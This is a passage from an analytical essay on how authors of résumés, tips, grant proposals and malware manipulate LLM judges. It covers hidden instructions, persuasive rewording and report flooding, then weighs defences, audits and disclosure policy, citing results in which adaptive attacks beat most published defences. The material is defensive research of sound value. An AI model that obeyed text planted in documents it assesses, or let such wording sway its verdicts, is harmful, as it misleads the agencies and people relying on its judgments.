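| 600 crafted | 90% | 828 | 33 |

With ordinary wording, the tool would flag the 200 added reports at the usual rate of 2%, and staff could still read every flagged report. An attacker would need 9,000 such reports, 45 times as many, to produce the same 180 extra flags.

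The backlog also remains after the attack ends. One flood leaves 168 flagged reports unread. If later batches are normal, staff have time for only 12 old reports per batch after reading the 288 new ones, so clearing the backlog would take 14 batches. At the volume ICE estimates, a batch of 10,000 tips would arrive in about a week, so an agency with these invented rates would need about 14 weeks to recover.

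Random selection is a simplification. If staff start with the highest-scoring reports, they may read the crafted ones first, because the attacker wrote them to score well. But staff who notice that 200 reports share the same phrasing could set them aside in minutes. The attack would then do much less harm unless the attacker varied the text, which is easy with a language model.

### Why a successful case would probably stay hidden

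ICE's tip line gives accusers a clear opportunity for manipulation because a language model summarises and categorises what they write. In experiments on other tasks, changing only the wording has changed models' verdicts. But there is no public example of phrasing that misled an LLM triage system, at ICE or anywhere else.

That absence is only weak evidence that such systems are safe, because few people could discover a case. The accuser has good reason to keep quiet and may not know whether the wording helped. The accused may never learn that a tip existed. An investigator who visits an address and finds nothing wrong will probably record the tip as unfounded without asking why the tool ranked it so high.

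An agency that noticed such manipulation would have some reason not to publish it, since the details could help the next attacker, and it may also want to avoid embarrassment. Callers openly boasted about flooding ICE's VOICE hotline, yet about 18 months passed before internal emails contradicted ICE's denial.

The National Endowment for the Humanities' use of ChatGPT came out in court because grantees knew they had lost their funding and could sue. Someone whom officers quietly investigated and cleared has no comparable reason to sue.

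Even a leaked tip would prove little without evidence that the tool would have put the same allegation, in plainer words, in a less urgent category. DHS could check this by rewriting false tips in neutral language and comparing the tool's results, much as a security company could rescan malware with its comment removed. Outsiders can't run this test without knowing the model, its instructions and the list of categories.

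## Tests of defences and the case for secrecy

The government's description of the ICE tip tool mentions no safeguard against manipulative text, although researchers have proposed many. Most of these defences do well against a fixed set of known attacks. That is a weak test, because a real attacker can see how a defence responds and try a different attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to them. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. On the scenarios where the researchers compared automated search with human attackers, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in an online contest collectively beat every scenario.

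These attackers had large computing budgets, many attempts and, in some tests, the defence's own confidence score. A grant applicant usually has none of these. The study therefore shows that the defences do not guarantee protection, but not how often a single blind attempt would succeed. Adapting is also getting easier, because anyone who can query the target can use a second language model to do it. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), the attacker is a language model that writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt.

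### Cleaning text and marking it off

An operator can start by cleaning each document with software that keeps only the text a reader would see, deletes invisible characters, replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets, and blanks out phrases that address the evaluator. In Barach's résumé benchmark, keeping only visible text cut the attack success rate from 100% to 33%, and all the filters together cut it to 16.7%. Filtering took under half a millisecond per document, but some reworded instructions still got through. The software also can't yet handle PDFs or word-processor files, which have more places to hide text.

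Barach's last step puts the résumé between markers and tells the model to treat everything inside them as material to assess, never as instructions. On the benchmark, this stopped every attack, even without any cleaning. But Barach's screener is simulated and always ignores instructions between the markers, whereas he expects a real model to respect the markers only partly.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested markers on real models in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* and found no benefit. LLM judges scored deliberately poor translations to which an attacker had added text meant to raise the score. Without a defence, about 60% of the attacks succeeded. The table's last column shows the share of honest texts that a filter accepted or, for the last five defences, how well the judge kept its usual scores on honest texts.

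| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Honest performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Block text that a language model finds improbable | 28% | 43% |
| The same check, a few sentences at a time | 22% | 40% |
| Ask another LLM whether the text is an attack | 27% | 67% |
| Split words into smaller pieces before judging | 17% | 30% |
| Put markers around the submission | 61% | 93% |
| Repeat the instructions after the submission | 64% | 92% |
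| Warn the judge in its prompt | 62% | 93% |
| Use a structured format with reserved markers | 60% | 84% |

The defences that stopped many attacks also did a lot of damage to honest texts. Asking another LLM was probably the best compromise, but it still rejected a third of honest submissions and adds a model call for every text. The attackers in this test did not adapt to the defences, so the figures in the middle column are optimistic.

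Warnings work better on some models than others. Mu and colleagues added a rule telling the model to reject any candidate who tried to cheat. On GPT-4o mini, the rule cut the success rate of attacks placed at the end of a résumé from 50.5% to 2.1%. But on Qwen3 8B, it cut the success rate of a false notice about the job's requirements only from 68% to 61%.

Developers can also train a model to separate instructions from evidence. Mu and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary examples, inserted an unrelated instruction into each, and trained a model to point it out. This training reduced attack success by 15.4 percentage points and increased wrongful rejections by 10.4 points. The warning alone reduced attack success by 10.1 points and increased wrongful rejections by 12.5 points. Combining the training with the warning reduced attack success by 26.3 points. However, Nasr and colleagues report that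 one model with similar training let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of adaptive ones.

Fetterman recommends building malware scanners that always treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. That is the right aim, but current prompts and training don't reliably achieve it.

### Extraction, paraphrase and second opinions

Some defences change what the judge sees. One is fact extraction, in which a model fills in a form with fields such as employer, dates and qualifications, and the judge sees only the form. Self-praise should disappear because the form has no field for it, but false facts survive, since an invented job fits the form as well as a real one. Zhang and colleagues reproduce six hidden passages from real résumés. Four contain no instruction, and an extractor would probably copy two of those four, a fake job description and a certification, into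 the form. Nasr and colleagues did not test extraction, so its benefit against an adaptive attacker is plausible but unmeasured.

Alternatively, a model can paraphrase the submission in neutral language before the judge reads it, which should disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy this loses. It tested neutral paraphrasing as a weak form of attack, and its main fact-checker's accuracy fell from 94% to 91% on short claims and from 89% to 88% on longer ones. The protection is limited because a good paraphrase preserves a false claim, and the paraphrasing model may itself follow a hidden instruction.

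An operator can also consult two different models and send disagreements to a person. Suppose a manipulated text fools each model 20% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, it would fool both only 4% of the time. But different models tend to make the same mistakes. With the correlation of about 0.65 that Kim, Garg and colleagues found for résumé ratings, the text would fool both models about 14% of the time:

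0.2² + 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144.

Disagreement between judges can also be a poor warning sign. Sarkar's two judges had a kappa of 0.49 on ordinary Consumer Duty promotions and 0.16 on stuffed ones. If each judge passed half of the texts, they would disagree on about 25% of the ordinary promotions and 42% of the stuffed ones. A firm's compliance team that reviewed only the disagreements would have to read about a quarter of the ordinary promotions and would still miss more than half of the stuffed ones.

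Both models should at least process every text, because a lightweight filter that selects which texts reach the better model can fail as Sarkar's cascade did.

Adding more filters has similar limits. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that individual filters missed a significant share of adaptive attacks on LLM judges, and that combining filters helped but did not solve the problem.

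### Retraining on new attacks

Frequent retraining was the one effective remedy in Lowd and Meek's work on spam filters, and it still helps. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) retrained an LLM judge on a varied collection of short texts that it had wrongly approved. On texts held back from training, the judge's false approval rate was 10%, compared with 15% for a judge retrained with an earlier method. This suggests that variety matters more than volume, although the test used a fixed set of texts and no attacker adapted to the new judge.

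Retraining a classifier on new attacks also carries a risk, because the operator usually collects those attacks from outsiders. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders' submissions can corrupt a classifier retrained on them. An operator should therefore keep a set of test cases that no outsider supplied, and compare each new version with the old one on that set before using it.

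### Checking claims against records

All these defences rely on the author's account. A more promising approach is to compare that account with records the author doesn't control, such as a register of licences or an employer's confirmation.

Leite and colleagues used a language model to rewrite claims about facts in Wikipedia. Each rewrite used one of 15 persuasion techniques, such as slogans or appeals to popularity, without changing whether the claim was true. Of the false claims that the fact-checker had caught before the rewrite, 31% to 32% got past it when the technique was chosen at random and the fact-checker saw only the claim. When it also saw the relevant Wikipedia passages, the rate fell to 4% to 7%.

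That is a large improvement against an author who has to guess. But an attacker who could test all 15 versions and keep the best still succeeded with 76% of the short claims and 43% of the longer ones. The evidence also made the checker wrongly reject more reworded true claims, with the rate rising from 22% to 39% for the short claims and from 30% to 45% for the longer ones.

Vague wording did the most damage. An exact number of days is much easier to disprove from a record than "about a month and a half". Vagueness also made it harder for a search program to find the right record, a problem the main test avoided by supplying the correct passages. Operators can reduce both problems by asking for dates, amounts and licence numbers in separate fields, and by treating a submission with a missing answer as incomplete.

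Some records are out of date, and an agency may need legal authority to consult them. Records also cannot show whether an advertisement is fair, so this defence works best for rules that depend on checkable facts.

### When the tool gives no verdict

Every enforcement tool needs a third outcome, "not reviewed", besides "allowed" and "violation". If the model refuses, returns output the software can't read, or receives only part of a file, the system should record the item as "not reviewed" and send it to a person.

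The alternatives are worse, because a pipeline that passes these items lets malware authors through if they insert a refusal trigger, while rejecting the items would also block a toxicologist's legitimate grant proposal for mentioning poisons.

Malformed output is common enough to matter even when nobody is attacking. In Sarkar's experiment, the LLM judge returned malformed output for 7% to 16% of the ordinary promotions, and Sarkar calculated accuracy on the rest. That is reasonable in research, but it would lead an operator to overestimate how often the tool is right. If 10% of outputs are unusable and 96% of the others are correct, the tool gives a correct verdict on only about 86% of all items.

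Truncation is harder to notice, because the model may return a confident verdict on the part it received. The software can detect truncation by comparing the lengths of the extracted text and the text it sent to the model.

Attackers could exploit this policy by submitting many files that provoke refusals. ESET has warned that they might use the delays caused by human review. Giving unreviewed items their own queue and staff would protect the main queue. Reviewers could also handle files that contain the same planted passage as a group.

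### Manipulation as evidence

Trying to manipulate the tool can help expose the author. According to Check Point's *AI Evasion*, the model that detected the "no malware" sample also reported the attempted prompt injection.

Barach makes a similar argument about résumés. Applicants can easily reword an instruction to avoid a list of suspicious phrases. But hiding the instruction is suspicious whatever it says, and if they leave it visible, a recruiter may read it. Barach's detector caught every hidden passage and missed only four visible ones.

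The argument is much weaker for persuasive wording, because applicants normally write confidently about their achievements, whereas a hidden command has hardly any innocent purpose in a résumé. Even concealed text doesn't prove that the applicant is unqualified or that they added it, since it may have come from a template or a résumé-writing service.

False alarms also matter more than Barach's results suggest. The detector flagged none of 32 clean résumés, but with so small a sample, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 9%. Zhang and colleagues found hidden manipulation in roughly 1% of résumés. If 1% of 10,000 résumés were manipulated, a detector with a 9% false positive rate would flag about 94 manipulated résumés and 890 clean ones. Barach sensibly recommends sending flagged résumés to a person with the evidence attached, instead of rejecting them automatically.

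### An audit with paired texts

*Can You Trick the Grader?* proposes that a fair judge should give an answer the same score whatever rhetoric surrounds it. An agency can test its own tool against that standard without knowing how the model works.

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) has a good design. The study used 102 candidate profiles, each in five forms: the original, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one polished by an AI, and one with the kind of disorder that text extraction causes. An automatic check tested whether each text kept the required facts and added no new skills, and 505 of the 510 texts passed.

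An agency could adapt this in five steps:

1. Choose several hundred past cases, including some that were close.
2. Write each case in at least two ways, with the same facts. One version should be plain, and another should use the approved-sounding or alarming language that a manipulator might choose.
3. Ask people who don't know the tool's verdicts to confirm that the facts match.
4. Run every version several times.
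5. Count how often the verdict changes between versions, and how often it changes when the text is identical.

The last comparison matters because many models give slightly different answers to the same text each time. Suppose 60 of 400 pairs get different verdicts, a rate of 15%, while identical texts get different verdicts 4% of the time. Wording then accounts for roughly 11 of the 15 percentage points. If 50 of the 60 changes favour the manipulative version, authors can exploit the difference. An even split would suggest that the tool is just inconsistent.

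The agency should report results for each rule, since Sarkar's judge withstood stuffing on one principle and failed on another. Each rule needs enough pairs to estimate the rate of change precisely. If 8 of 50 pairs change, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%.

Testing for differences between groups requires a second kind of pair. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) made twelve versions of each résumé, with identical professional content but different cues to the candidate's identity. An agency could combine the two designs to see whether plain wording disadvantages some groups more than others. New York City already requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an audit of selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but those figures don't measure sensitivity to wording.

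Fixed pairs will still understate what a determined attacker can do, so the agency should also hire people to attack the tool and give them as many attempts and as much feedback as a real author would have. That could mean hundreds of attempts in an afternoon for a platform, but only one for a grant programme.

### The limits of human review

Most of these safeguards end by sending the case to a person, but a reviewer who reads the tool's explanation first may accept it even when it is wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Danry and others in which deliberately misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate explanations or no explanation. If an author's wording misleads the model, the model's explanation could pass the error on to the reviewer in a more convincing form.

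To keep human review from becoming a formality, as it did with the humanities grants, reviewers should read the original text and record a provisional view before they see the tool's verdict. This takes longer, so an agency may have to reserve it for serious cases. Managers can also slip in cases with known answers, including some the tool got wrong, and count how often reviewers overrule the tool. If they almost never do, the agency is getting little protection from the reviews it pays for.

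### How much to keep secret

An audit would produce a list of wordings that sway the tool, and few people would want the agency to publish that list. People disagree more about how much else the agency should withhold.

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes how people who learn what an operator measures can change it without changing the quality it stands for. Hardt and colleagues illustrated the same problem with books in the home. Bambauer and Zarsky don't treat all gaming as harmful, but their account explains why an operator would worry about having to publish its criteria.

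Cofone and Strandburg (2019) reply in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that people can game algorithms in fewer situations than operators tend to claim, even after substantial disclosure. To game an algorithm, people must learn about a feature that they can change with reasonable effort or expense and that is only loosely tied to what the operator wants to know. They also argue that decision-makers may prefer more secrecy than is good for society.

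Tools that judge text meet those conditions unusually well, as the tea seller's rewording shows, so Cofone and Strandburg's argument gives little support to publishing a marketplace's word list. It also gives little support to relying on the list, because a tool that works only while its criteria are secret will fail when they leak.

People can also work out criteria without a leak, as the unofficial word lists at NIH show. Some attacks, such as the copied malware comment, don't require knowing the criteria. In the model in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, keeping the current classifier secret can even lead the decision-maker to make many more mistakes than revealing it to everyone would. People in that model who can't see the current classifier respond to a weighted average of past ones.

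The tests of defences, especially Leite and colleagues' experiment, suggest that feedback helps an attacker more than the published rules do. An operator can withhold scores, limit rapid resubmission and delay automated responses without hiding the rules. However, these measures also make honest users wait longer to find out why a filter wrongly blocked their posts.

A more serious problem with keeping the rules secret is that people can't challenge a criterion they don't know about, and the criterion may be unlawful, as it was for the humanities grants. Secrecy also favours people with connections, who can share what they learn, over applicants working alone.

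European Union law reflects both concerns. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post and whether they used automated means. Larger platforms must also offer a complaint process that doesn't rely on software alone. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about a credit check that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must let a regulator or court weigh the competing interests.

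US law has no general equivalent. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold law enforcement techniques and guidelines if disclosure could reasonably be expected to help people circumvent the law. ICE could plausibly use that exemption to withhold its tip tool's prompt. The case for withholding the tool's error rates is much weaker, because an informant would learn very little from them about what to write.

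A reasonable compromise is for the agency to disclose that it uses a tool, publish the rules the tool applies and its audit results, and give people specific reasons for a final decision against them. The agency could keep the prompt, thresholds and known weaknesses from the public but show them to independent auditors and courts. Someone who appeals may also need the prompt, in which case a court could order its release, as happened with the humanities grants.

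### When disclosure changes conduct

Publishing a criterion helps most when meeting it honestly is cheaper than pretending to. Suppose the marketplace announces that every herbal tea needs a laboratory safety test. A test costs the seller $300, while claiming to have one costs her about $1 of effort. If the marketplace checks 5% of claims and charges $2,000 for a false one, lying costs her about $101 on average:

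1 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 101.

A seller who cares only about money will lie. If the marketplace checks 20% of claims, the expected cost of lying rises to $401, and she will buy the test. Raising the charge to $8,000 would in theory have the same effect, but a larger penalty does more harm when the checker makes a mistake.

This works only because "I have a test certificate" is either true or false. "Traditional support for healthy blood sugar" is too vague to punish as a lie, so publishing a rule against such phrases would mostly lead sellers to find new ones. Agencies can safely publish direct questions about conduct, because a false answer is still a lie even if the seller knew the question in advance.

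Under US law, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. That covers a grant applicant who lies about a study and an informant who invents an offence, but not someone who replaces "diverse" with "various". The Digital Services Act is milder on false reports, requiring platforms to warn users who frequently submit clearly unfounded reports and, if they continue, to stop processing their reports for a time.

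Informants who honestly suspect trafficking but turn out to be wrong should not be penalised, or the agency will lose true tips along with false ones. Anonymous informants are hard to punish, so an agency that accepts anonymous tips has to rely more on checking the allegation before it acts against the person named.
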